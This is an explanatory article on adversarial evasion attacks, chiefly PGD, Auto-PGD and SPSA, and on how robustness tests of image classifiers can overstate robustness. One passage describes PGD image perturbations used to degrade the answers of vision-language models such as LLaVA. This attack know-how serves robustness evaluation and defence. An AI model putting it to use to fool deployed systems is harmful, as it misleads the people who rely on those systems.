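# PGD and SPSA attacks on deep networks: how they differ and why robustness tests use both

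## What a robustness test measures and what an attacker can see

Projected gradient descent (PGD) and simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) are two ways to attack a trained neural network. Both start from an ordinary input, usually an image, and search for a small change that makes the network's output wrong. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls these evasion attacks, meaning attacks that alter inputs after training and leave the network unchanged. Researchers mostly use them to test the robustness of their own or each other's networks. Robustness is usually measured as the share of inputs on which an attack fails, so the reliability of the measure depends on the attack used.

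### The network and its loss

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. It receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. The network uses these numbers to compute a score for each class, and it predicts the class with the highest score. The raw scores are called logits, and a final step usually converts them into probabilities that add up to one.

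Robustness tests often use three public image datasets. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes, such as ships and frogs. ImageNet contains larger photographs, and its usual version has a thousand classes.

The loss measures how wrong the network is on one input. A common loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. For a picture of a frog, the loss is about 0.1 if the network gives "frog" a probability of 90%, and about 2.3 if it gives 10%. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its scores. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) explain in the lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* that an attacker instead holds the weights fixed and changes the input to raise the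 loss.

The input gradient is the natural guide for that search. For each number in the image, it gives the rate at which the loss changes as that number increases. An attacker who has the network's weights can compute it efficiently with backpropagation, the routine that computes gradients during training.

### The ε-ball

An adversarial example is an input, changed within an allowed limit, that the network gets wrong. Without a limit, the attacker could replace an image of a frog with one of a ship. Most of the tests discussed here set the limit in the ℓ∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any single pixel value. With a perturbation budget ε of 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a pixel value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and every other value in the image can change by as much at the same time. The set of all images within the limit is called the ε-ball, although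 in this norm it is shaped like a box.

How large ε should be depends on the data. MNIST tests often allow 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would ruin a photograph but leaves a digit readable because nearly every pixel is either ink or blank paper. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than half the range can turn any image into a uniform grey that no classifier can label correctly. They made this point to challenge an earlier paper that had reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7.

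The ℓ∞ limit poorly describes what real attackers do. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without optimisation. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that the norm-bounded setting is highly limited, but defend it because it is precise enough for careful work and because a network that fails there will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

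### One step along the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to explain why such small changes can have a large effect. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of *n* pixel values, and the weights have average magnitude *m*. Changing each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by ε*mn*, so the effect grows with the number of pixels even when the limit on each pixel's change stays the same. Random noise has much less effect because its upward and downward changes mostly cancel. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If the weights are equal in magnitude, changing each value by ε in a random direction typically moves the score about 1/55 as much as changing them all in the direction of their weights' signs.

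Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are linear enough over short distances for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) puts the input gradient in the place of the weights and takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(m_\theta(x), y)\big)$$

Here *m*<sub>θ</sub> is the network with weights θ, *y* is the correct class and ℓ is the loss. Only the sign of the gradient matters, because an ℓ∞ limit allows every pixel to change by the maximum amount at once. On MNIST at ε = 0.25, a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the images that FGSM produced. Training with random noise of the same size reduced the error rate only to 86.2%.

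For a linear classifier, FGSM finds the exact worst case. It raised the error rate of one such model, which distinguished 3s from 7s, from 1.6% to 99%. In a deep network, the gradient describes the loss only near the starting image, so one long step can easily miss an adversarial example elsewhere in the ball. Carlini and colleagues later warned that FGSM was never meant as a strong test of robustness and that nobody should rely on it alone.

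### True risk and measured risk

What one would like to know about a network is how it does at the worst point in each ball. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, write this true adversarial risk as

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x' \in N_\epsilon(x)} \ell(m_\theta(x'), y)\Big]$$

where *D* is the distribution that the images come from and *N*<sub>ε</sub>(*x*) is the ε-ball around *x*. The outer expectation gives no trouble, since an average over a thousand or so test images estimates it well. The maximum is the hard part. Around a single CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8 there can be as many as 17<sup>3072</sup> different whole-valued images, a number with nearly 3,800 digits. Sampling some of them at random is not much use either. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time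 in a billion: a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of turning up a failure, while an attacker goes looking for exactly that case.

So testers run an attack *f*, which takes an image and returns one point in its ball, and they record the loss there. This gives the measured risk:

$$\hat{L}(\theta, f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(m_\theta(f(\theta, x, y)), y)\big]$$

The loss at the point an attack returns cannot exceed the maximum over the ball, so the measured risk is never higher than the true risk. The test can therefore overestimate a network's robustness but never underestimate it. Ordinary error on a held-out test set, by contrast, can be too high or too low, and these errors even out.

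Papers usually report accuracy rather than risk. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, robust accuracy, the share of test inputs still classified correctly after a given attack, is one minus the measured risk. It is therefore an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy. Suppose an attack breaks 500 of 1,000 test images. Anyone can confirm those 500 failures by feeding the altered images to the network, but the attack may have missed adversarial examples for the other 500, so the true figure on this test set could be anything from 0% to 50%. A lower limit would require a mathematical proof that some balls contain no adversarial example. Carlini and colleagues judged in 2019 that such proofs often required too much computation to be feasible even for modestly sized networks, and in 2025 NIST still listed the amount of computation required as the drawback of formal verification.

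Stronger attacks lowered the upper limit on robust accuracy for a CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attack. The network scored 87.3% on unaltered images. At ε = 8, its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7-step PGD, and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated its robust accuracy by at least 10.3 percentage points, since a stronger attack might push accuracy below 45.8%.

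Uesato and colleagues give the gap between the two risks a name, the network's *obscurity* to the attack:

$$\text{Obscurity}(\theta, f) = L(\theta) - \hat{L}(\theta, f)$$

Obscurity depends on both the network and the attack, since one attack may miss a network's adversarial examples while another finds them. Researchers usually cannot compute obscurity, because its definition includes the true risk, but any stronger attack gives a lower bound on it. The 10.3 points above are such a bound for FGSM.

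A high score after an attack can thus come from either a strong network or a weak attack. Liao and colleagues won a 2017 competition on adversarial examples with a defence that cleaned each image with a second network before classifying it. When Uesato and colleagues tested it on ImageNet at ε = 2, using adversarial examples computed on the undefended classifier, it kept 75% accuracy. They then treated the cleaner and the classifier as one network and ran PGD on the whole, and accuracy fell to 0%. This is a rare case in which the defence's obscurity to the first attack is known exactly, because accuracy cannot fall any further. All 75 points of apparent robustness were due to that obscurity. According to NIST, researchers in this field have repeatedly published defences after testing them against fairly weak attackers, and others have then broken them.

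### Four kinds of access

Which attacks are possible depends on what the attacker can see. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, sorted attacks by the information each one needs. NIST uses much the same division, and *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) still separates score-based from decision-based attacks. The older term "black-box" covers everything short of full access, so it is too broad for comparing PGD with SPSA.

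**White-box access** means that the attacker has the network's architecture and weights, and so can compute gradients. Few outsiders have this access. Testers grant it partly because they want to measure the worst case and partly because of Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. Carlini and colleagues let the defender keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input qualify, but a fixed random vector added to the network's scores does not, because an attacker who knows the original scores can recover the vector by subtraction. A network that withstands every white-box attack also withstands attackers who know less, but a network that withstands those attackers may still fail against a white-box attack.

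**Score access** means that the attacker can submit inputs and read the output scores but cannot see inside the network. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) gives commercial examples. Clarifai's detector for unsafe images returned a probability for any picture sent to it. Google Cloud Vision returned scores for only a few top classes, and those scores did not add up to one.

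**Label-only access** gives the attacker the predicted class but no score. Google Photos worked roughly this way, showing users labels without confidence scores. The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues needs only the label. It starts with an image that the network already gets wrong, such as pure noise, and takes small random steps towards the original picture, keeping a step only if the label stays wrong.

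Ilyas and colleagues found that withholding information from an attacker slowed the attack but did rather little to stop it. They set themselves the hard task of making an ImageNet network output one particular wrong class, chosen at random, within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. They succeeded on 99.2% of images when they could see the scores for all classes, 93.6% when they could see only the top class and its score, and 90% when they could see only the top label. The number of queries they needed rose steeply as they had less information.

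In a **transfer attack**, the attacker computes adversarial examples on a different network, often one trained for the purpose, and then tries them on the target. The search needs no access to the target, but success depends heavily on how similar the two networks are. Mądry and colleagues tested this with 7-step PGD on their CIFAR-10 network, which had 87.3% accuracy on clean images. Accuracy fell to 50.0% on examples computed on the network itself, 64.2% on examples from a second copy trained separately in the same way, and 86.0% on examples from a copy trained only on ordinary images. A tester who had used only the last source would have concluded that the network was almost immune.

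These are minimum requirements, and a tester who has the weights can still run an attack that doesn't use them. Uesato and colleagues could see inside the networks they tested, but they used SPSA because a search that uses only outputs can succeed under gradient masking, where computed gradients fail to point towards adversarial examples that do exist. PGD takes repeated steps along the gradient of the loss and projects the result back into the ε-ball after each one. SPSA also moves in steps and stays within the ball, but it estimates each direction by shifting all the pixels at once in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and comparing the network's scores.

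## How PGD works, step by step

PGD repeats one short calculation. From the current image $x^t$ it produces the next one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(m_\theta(x^t), y)\big)\Big)$$

PGD uses the same gradient as FGSM but recomputes it at each new image. The step size α is the distance each pixel moves in one step. The projection Π brings the image back into the ε-ball if a step takes it outside. Mathematicians first used the method to minimise functions within set limits, which is why its name includes "descent". An attacker wants to increase the loss, so here PGD descends on the negative of the loss.

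### The sign and the projection

Over a short distance, the change in the loss is roughly a sum over all pixels of the pixel's gradient times the pixel's move. Write $g_i$ for the gradient at pixel *i* and $\delta_i$ for its move. If no pixel may move by more than α, then

$$\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i \;\le\; \alpha \sum_i |g_i|$$

The two sides are equal when every pixel moves by exactly α in the direction of its gradient's sign, so this is the steepest step in the ℓ∞ norm. Mądry and colleagues give the same argument in their lecture notes. Other norms have different rules. An ℓ2 limit caps the straight-line distance between the old image and the new one, so all the pixels share one limit. The best step then follows the gradient itself, and the pixels with the largest gradients move most.

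Suppose an image has two pixels, both at 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, with α = 0.01, ε = 0.03 and a gradient of (2, −0.1) that stays the same as the image changes. The loss is twenty times as sensitive to the first pixel as to the second, but PGD moves both by 0.01, the first up and the second down.

| Step | After adding the signed step | After clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.51, 0.49) | (0.51, 0.49) |
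| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 3 | (0.53, 0.47) | (0.53, 0.47) |
| 4 | (0.54, 0.46) | (0.53, 0.47) |

Every later step ends at (0.53, 0.47) too. The first step, which uses only the sign of the gradient, raises the loss by about 0.021. If we instead used the raw gradient and scaled it to move the first pixel by the same 0.01, the second pixel would move by only 0.0005 and the loss would rise by about 0.02005. The sign step therefore raises the loss about 5% more in this two-pixel example. The difference can be much larger in a photograph, where thousands of pixels may have small gradients.

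Projecting an image means moving it to the nearest allowed point. Because the ℓ∞ ball is a box, PGD can do this by clipping each pixel separately, here to the range from 0.47 to 0.53. Implementations also clip to the range of valid pixel values, so a pixel that starts at 0.99 can rise only to 1.

FGSM would have reached (0.53, 0.47) in a single step, so PGD has no advantage in this example because the gradient never changes. In a real network, the gradient does change. Suppose its second component turns positive once the image reaches (0.52, 0.48), so that lowering the second pixel further would reduce the loss. PGD's third step then goes to (0.53, 0.49), while FGSM still sets the second pixel to 0.47.

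### Starts, steps and restarts

Testers often start PGD at a random point in the ball instead of at the original image. They may then rerun it from other random points and count the input as broken if any run finds an adversarial example, so extra restarts can lower the measured accuracy but never raise it. Restarts also add computation, because each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. For a single image, 20 runs of 100 steps take 2,000 forward and 2,000 backward passes.

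The step size and the number of steps together limit how far a pixel's value can change. A pixel that starts at one edge of its allowed range has to move 2ε to reach the other. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3, so a pixel could move at most 0.4, less than the 0.6 needed to cross the range. Their 7-step attack on CIFAR-10 used steps of 2 with ε = 8, so a pixel could move at most 14 of the 16 needed. Both attacks were therefore unable to reach some corners of the ball from some starting points.

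Steps that are too short can leave PGD weaker than FGSM, its one-step version. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports this on two cybersecurity datasets, whose inputs are tabular measurements rather than images. With steps of 0.01, PGD did less damage than FGSM. It grew stronger as the steps got longer, and overtook FGSM at 0.05. If PGD does less damage than FGSM, a tester should check PGD's settings before concluding that the network is robust.

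Mądry and colleagues also tested PGD on networks they had trained with it. In this method, called adversarial training, the trainer runs the attack on each batch of training images and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the resulting images. Their MNIST network kept 95.6% accuracy under FGSM and 93.2% under PGD with 40 steps and one start. Raising the steps to 100 lowered accuracy to 91.8%. Using 20 starts with 40 steps lowered it more, to 90.4%, and making both changes lowered it to 89.3%. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD, and no other settings they tried lowered it significantly further.

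### 100,000 starts

PGD only climbs uphill, so it isn't guaranteed to get near the point in the ball where the loss is highest. The loss of a deep network can have many local maxima, points from which every small move lowers it, and PGD stops making progress at whichever one it reaches. Earlier researchers had concluded that searching for the highest point was hopeless in general and settled for one-step approximations.

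Mądry and colleagues took a few images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and started PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball around each one, running it until the loss levelled off. They tested both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. For any given image and network, the final losses were close together, with no outliers. The runs reached many different maxima, which were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees.

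From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find maxima with much higher loss than PGD does. If so, a network that withstands PGD should withstand every other attack of that kind. They added that the experiment could not rule out an isolated maximum with a much higher loss, but showed that any such point was hard to find by following gradients.

The conjecture has held up quite well for their own networks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked the released versions with a better-tuned form of PGD. They reduced accuracy to 44.56% on the CIFAR-10 network and 89.40% on the MNIST network, close to the original figures.

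On some networks, the accuracy measured under PGD depends heavily on the number and size of the steps and the number of starts. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, studied networks trained with a penalty on the logits. An MNIST network trained with one such method, "logit squeezing", kept 70.6% accuracy at ε = 0.3 under PGD with the usual 40 steps of 0.01. Its accuracy fell to 39.0% with 200 steps of about 0.2, and to 5.0% with the same steps and 10,000 starts. In the same three tests, an adversarially trained network's accuracy fell only from 95.2% to 92.7% and then 88.0%.

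Mosbach and colleagues also plotted the final losses from 10,000 starts on a network from the same family. For some images the losses were spread out, and only well-placed starts led to an adversarial example. So the bunching that Mądry and colleagues saw occurs only in certain networks, and a tester can't assume it for a new one. The obvious danger is a network designed to give attackers misleading gradients, but PGD can also fail for the simpler reason that its settings are poorly chosen.

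### Why a fixed step stalls

A fixed step is too coarse near a maximum. Suppose the best value for the second pixel in the example above is 0.475. With steps of 0.01, PGD overshoots from 0.48 to 0.47, then back to 0.48, and keeps alternating until the tester stops it. Thousands of pixels can do this at once. With a much smaller step, PGD would settle closer to the peak, but it would also move across the ball more slowly and be more likely to end up on a poor peak nearby.

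Croce and Hein showed the effect by running PGD for 1,000 steps on adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, with seven step sizes from 2ε down to ε/100. In nearly every case the loss levelled off after a few steps, below what a better search could reach. With the smallest step sizes, the loss took longer to level off but did not end up higher. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of a PGD attack's strength, although papers often quote it as one.

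No one step size suits all networks, either. Croce and Hein ran PGD on 43 networks from published defence papers with steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε. Steps of ε/4, combined with momentum (explained below), did best on average. But large steps worked better on a CIFAR-10 network that Zhang and Xu had published in 2020, where steps of ε/10 left 71.7% accuracy and steps of 2ε left 62.5%. On another, by Shafahi and colleagues, small steps worked better, leaving 44.5% accuracy compared with 48.8% for the large ones. A step of 2ε spans the whole box, which makes PGD closer to a random search with some guidance from the gradient. When such large steps work best, the gradient is probably a poor guide over short distances.

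### When the loss goes flat

The loss that PGD climbs can fail as well. Let $z_i$ be the logit of class *i* and $p_i$ its probability, with *y* the correct class. The gradient of cross-entropy is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

If the network is almost certain of the correct class, $p_y$ is close to 1 and all the other probabilities are close to 0, so every term in the gradient is close to zero. In exact arithmetic this would be harmless, because PGD uses only the gradient's sign. But a computer rounds a gradient that is too small to represent to exactly zero. Its sign is then zero, and PGD leaves the pixel unchanged.

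A network can reach this point without being any harder to fool. For example, if its logits for an image are 10, 8 and 2 and the first class is correct, it gives that class a probability of 88%. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change the ranking of the classes for any image, so exactly the same adversarial examples exist. But the second class's probability falls to about 10<sup>−87</sup>, far below the smallest positive number in the usual single-precision format, which is about 10<sup>−45</sup>.

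Croce and Hein found vanishing gradients in a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues (2019). They ran 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy at ε = 0.031, first on the original logits and then on the logits divided by 10, 100 and 1,000. On the original logits, the gradient was zero for almost every pixel value and the attack had almost no effect. Dividing the logits restored the gradient, and the measured accuracy fell sharply, although the division did not change the network's predictions. In their wider tests, the network scored 81.30% on clean images and 78.94% under all six versions of PGD on cross-entropy, whatever the step size. PGD with a different loss cut accuracy to about 40%. Atzmon and colleagues had themselves reported 43.17%, but anyone who tested their network with standard PGD alone would have greatly overestimated its robustness.

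The alternative loss uses the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit. The margin is positive when the network is right and negative when it is wrong, so the attacker tries to lower it. Carlini and Wagner made this objective popular, and many papers call it the CW loss, with the sign flipped so that the attacker raises it. Because it uses logits rather than probabilities, its gradient does not shrink as the network grows more confident. It still depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying them by 100 turns a margin of 2 into 200, and dividing them by a large enough number could in principle make this gradient vanish too.

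Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR), which divides the margin by another difference between logits:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{\text{margin}}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. For logits of 10, 8 and 2, the DLR is −2/8, or −0.25. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives −200/800, which is the same value, and adding a constant to all of them doesn't change it either. The denominator uses the third-highest logit because, with the second-highest, the numerator and denominator would be equal for any correctly classified image and the loss would always be −1. With the third-highest, the DLR lies between −1 and 0 while the network is right and becomes positive only when it is wrong.

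The most effective loss varies by network. The table covers four of the CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein attacked, including one from 2020 by Pang and colleagues. Each figure is the network's lowest accuracy under any of Croce and Hein's six fixed-step versions of PGD with that loss.

| Network | Clean images | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.81% | 45.77% | 46.30% |
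| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30% | 78.94% | 40.21% | 44.45% |
| Zhang and Xu | 90.25% | 62.52% | 57.87% | 46.72% |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52% | 85.67% | 0.47% | 0.47% |

On the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, the choice of loss hardly matters, though cross-entropy does slightly better than the others. On the last network, cross-entropy makes the defence look very strong when there is practically none. Across all the networks and versions of PGD, the margin loss was at worst 21 percentage points behind DLR and never more than 5 ahead. Croce and Hein concluded that DLR was the safer of the two. Relying on a single loss would be a mistake, since trying a second takes only one more run.

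### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD (APGD) to address the step-size problem. The tester chooses the loss and the number of steps, and a fixed rule sets the rest, including the step size.

It begins with a step of 2ε, so the first moves jump right across the ball. Over the run the steps get shorter, and the search concentrates on the area around the best image so far. Each update also includes **momentum**, meaning that part of the previous move carries over into the next one. APGD first computes an ordinary PGD step, which leads to a proposed image *z*, and then combines the two:

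$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^k + 0.75\,(z - x^k) + 0.25\,(x^k - x^{k-1})\big)$$

In the two-pixel image, suppose the last move went from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.52, 0.48) and the gradient for the second pixel has just changed sign. With steps of 0.01, ordinary PGD would go to (0.53, 0.49). With momentum, the update goes to (0.53, 0.485), because the earlier downward move halves the second pixel's upward step. Momentum damps the back-and-forth movement that a fixed step produces, which matters most early on, when the steps are very large.

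APGD decides whether to halve the step size at certain **checkpoints**. In a run of 100 steps, these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The first interval is long to leave time to explore, and later ones are shorter because it takes less time to tell whether small steps are working. APGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, which means fewer than 17 out of 22 at the first checkpoint.

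APGD also halves the step if the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint, unless it already halved the step at that checkpoint. This second test catches cycles in which the loss rises three times and falls back on the fourth move, which satisfies the 75% rule without making progress. Whenever APGD halves the step, it goes back to the best image found so far and continues from there, on the idea that a finer search is most useful near the highest loss yet seen. At the end it reports the best image of the whole run, not the last one.

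The rule adapts to the number of steps available. Given more of them, APGD spends longer exploring, so its loss climbs more slowly at first and ends up higher. Croce and Hein compared it with fixed-step PGD on the 43 networks, giving both 100 steps and five starts. Their strongest fixed setting overall was PGD with the same momentum and steps of ε/4. These are the average robust accuracies, where lower means a stronger attack:

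| Loss | PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

APGD gains a modest 0.8 to 1.9 points over a setting that Croce and Hein could pick only after trying several, while APGD needs no such trials. It also beat the best of all six fixed-step versions on 32 of the 43 networks with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with DLR. It lost mainly on networks where the very large steps of 2ε worked best. On Zhang and Xu's network, for example, APGD on cross-entropy left 69.4% accuracy, while PGD with steps of 2ε cut it to 62.5%.

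Changing the loss made a bigger difference than changing the step rule. With fixed steps, switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss lowered the average by 4.4 points. About two-thirds of that drop comes from two networks, one by Atzmon and colleagues and one by Pang and colleagues, on which attacks using cross-entropy fail almost completely.

### Reading the path of an attack

PGD produces a series of images on its way to the final one, and some researchers examine the series for signs of how robust a network is. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, tested how reliable these signs are. The study used Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, and three copies of a small network. One was trained normally and the other two adversarially, at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. Durgule measured accuracy under PGD with 20 steps of size ε/4 and three random starts. The normally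 trained network got none of the 10,000 test images right. At a test budget of 0.2, the network trained at 0.1 kept 8.35% accuracy and the one trained at 0.2 kept 68.24%.

Durgule then recorded the path of a single PGD run on each of 3,000 images per network. The two adversarially trained networks had very similar loss curves, with final average losses only 0.052 apart. Durgule concludes that loss curves do not reliably reveal robustness. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the recorded runs used a budget of 0.1. The two networks were about equally robust at that budget, with 73.0% and 75.3% accuracy, so their curves should be similar. The contrast between 8% and 68% accuracy was measured at a larger budget.

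The results on gradient direction are more convincing. Durgule measured how closely each gradient pointed in the same direction as the one before it, on a scale where 1 means exactly the same direction. At the first step, the average was 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2. Their accuracies at this budget were nearly equal, so two networks can evidently be about equally robust even when one has much steadier gradients. The number of steps PGD needed before a network first misclassified an image separated the networks most clearly. That is not very surprising, since the share of images never misclassified during the 20 steps is nearly the same measure as robust accuracy. The study covers one small network design and one dataset.

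### PGD in current work

Researchers still set up PGD much as Mądry and colleagues did on CIFAR-10, where the step was a quarter of ε. *The Shape of Events* (2026) tests ImageNet classifiers with 10 steps of ε/4, which add up to 2.5ε, enough to move a pixel from one edge of its allowed range to the other. *MemLoss* (2025), which proposes a form of adversarial training, uses 40 steps of 0.01 and five restarts at ε = 8/255, so each step is about a third of ε. APGD's settings have also barely changed. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it with the original first step of 2ε and 75% threshold, and takes its main robustness figures from AutoAttack, a suite of attacks that includes APGD.

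Many papers now check whether a stronger PGD would have changed their results. It may not change which of two networks is more vulnerable. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares image models that use two versions of attention, the mechanism that relates different parts of an input. Three random restarts raised PGD's success rate on all the models, but those with the newer version of attention remained more vulnerable.

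*MemLoss* uses the check differently. More steps and restarts lowered the accuracy of its CIFAR-10 network only slightly, which the paper takes as a sign that the attack was near full strength and the gradients were sound. That inference is shaky, because the network of Atzmon and colleagues, whose gradients were almost all zero, scored 78.94% at every step size with cross-entropy. Accuracy that stays flat under stronger settings can mean that the attack has found every adversarial example there is, or that it is not working at all. Changing the loss is a better way to tell the two apart, and *MemLoss* also runs PGD with the CW loss, as well as AutoAttack.

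PGD also works against models that answer questions about images. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, attacked LLaVA-1.5-13B and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision on 500 questions. The update rule is the same as for a classifier, but the loss is the cross-entropy on the model's text output, and the attacker changes only the image. The attacks used 5 to 30 steps, with more for larger perturbation budgets. LLaVA's accuracy fell from 87.4% on clean images to 79.0% at ε = 8/255 and 51.4% at ε = 255/255.

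The last figure, 51.4% at 255/255, is a reason to doubt the others. At that budget every pixel may take any value, so the attacker can replace the whole picture and leave the model nothing to read an answer from. Some of the 51.4% may be questions that a model can guess without looking. The scoring was also lenient, since it accepted an answer that contained a correct one or formed part of one. But the attack may also have been weak. Llama's results suggest this too, since its accuracy was 33.0% at 8/255 and 37.4% at 128/255. The larger ball contains every image in the smaller one, so on the same questions the true worst-case accuracy cannot rise with the budget. With only 500 questions, chance could account for some of the increase. Even so, these figures are better read as loose upper limits on the two models' robustness than as measurements of it.

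## How SPSA works, step by step

SPSA follows the same loop as PGD, except that it estimates the direction of each step from the network's outputs. The most direct way to estimate a gradient is to change one pixel value at a time. The attacker measures the loss with the value raised by a small amount δ and again with it lowered by δ, then divides the difference by 2δ. This takes two evaluations of the network per value, so each step takes 2*D* evaluations for an image with *D* values. That is 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image and 301,056 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input size for ImageNet networks.

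*Multivariate stochastic approximation using a simultaneous perturbation gradient approximation* (Spall, 1992) introduced a gradient estimate that takes two evaluations, regardless of how many values there are. It helps engineers tune systems that they can measure but cannot describe with equations, and was not designed to fool neural networks. *An Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization* (Spall, 1998) gives a city's traffic lights as an example. Adjusting the timing of one light at a time and measuring the traffic after each change would take years or decades. Adjusting all of them at once cuts this to several months.

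### One pair of evaluations

SPSA draws a random vector *v* with one entry for each pixel value. Each entry is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The attacker evaluates the loss at two images, one shifted by δ*v* and the other by −δ*v*, and computes

$$\hat g = \frac{\ell(x+\delta v)-\ell(x-\delta v)}{2\delta}\;v$$

Here ℓ(*x*) is the network's loss on image *x*. The fraction is a single number, the slope of the loss along *v*. Multiplying it by *v* gives an estimate of the slope with respect to each pixel value. Spall's formula divides by each entry of *v* instead, which gives the same result when the entries are +1 or −1.

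The two-pixel image from the PGD example has both pixels at 0.50 and a gradient of (2, −0.1). We'll assume its loss is 1 and δ is 0.01.

| *v* | Loss at *x* + δ*v* | Loss at *x* − δ*v* | Slope along *v* | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.019 | 0.981 | 1.9 | (1.9, 1.9) |
| (1, −1) | 1.021 | 0.979 | 2.1 | (2.1, −2.1) |

The first estimate has the wrong sign for the second pixel, because both pixels moved together and the first pixel caused nearly all of the change in the loss. The second estimate has the right signs, but its value for the second pixel is 21 times its true size. Their average is (2, −0.1), the exact gradient. The two remaining draws, (−1, −1) and (−1, 1), give the same estimates, since reversing *v* swaps the two shifted images.

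The same cancellation works for any number of pixels. If the loss is linear over short distances, the slope along *v* is the sum of all the $v_j g_j$, and the estimate for pixel *i* is

$$\hat g_i = g_i + \sum_{j\neq i} v_i v_j\, g_j$$

Each product $v_i v_j$ is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the sum averages to zero and leaves the true gradient. A real loss also curves, so the estimate is slightly wrong even on average. Spall shows that this bias is proportional to δ², so halving δ cuts it to about a quarter.

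### How noisy the estimate is

The sum in that formula is noise from all the other pixels. Its variance at pixel *i* is the sum of their squared gradients, which is ‖*g*‖² − $g_i^2$, where ‖*g*‖ is the length of the gradient. Adding this up over all *D* values gives an expected squared error of (*D* − 1)‖*g*‖². In the two-pixel example *D* − 1 is 1 and ‖*g*‖² is 4.01, and both estimates in the table do have a squared error of exactly 4.01. Averaging *n* independent pairs divides the expected error by *n*:

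$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g - g\|^2 = \frac{(D-1)\,\|g\|^2}{n}$$

*On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators for Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) reaches the same factor of *D* − 1 for a single direction picked at random from a sphere, and points out that the error remains even if one measures the slope along that direction exactly. ("Zeroth-order" methods use only a function's values, never its gradient.) According to *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025), no way of choosing the random direction can bring the factor below *D* − 1 if the estimate is to be right on average.

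For an attack, what matters is how well the estimate points in the gradient's direction. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The averaged estimate consists of the true gradient plus noise, and its squared length is about ‖*g*‖²(1 + (*D* − 1)/*n*). The cosine is therefore about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(D-1)/n}}$$

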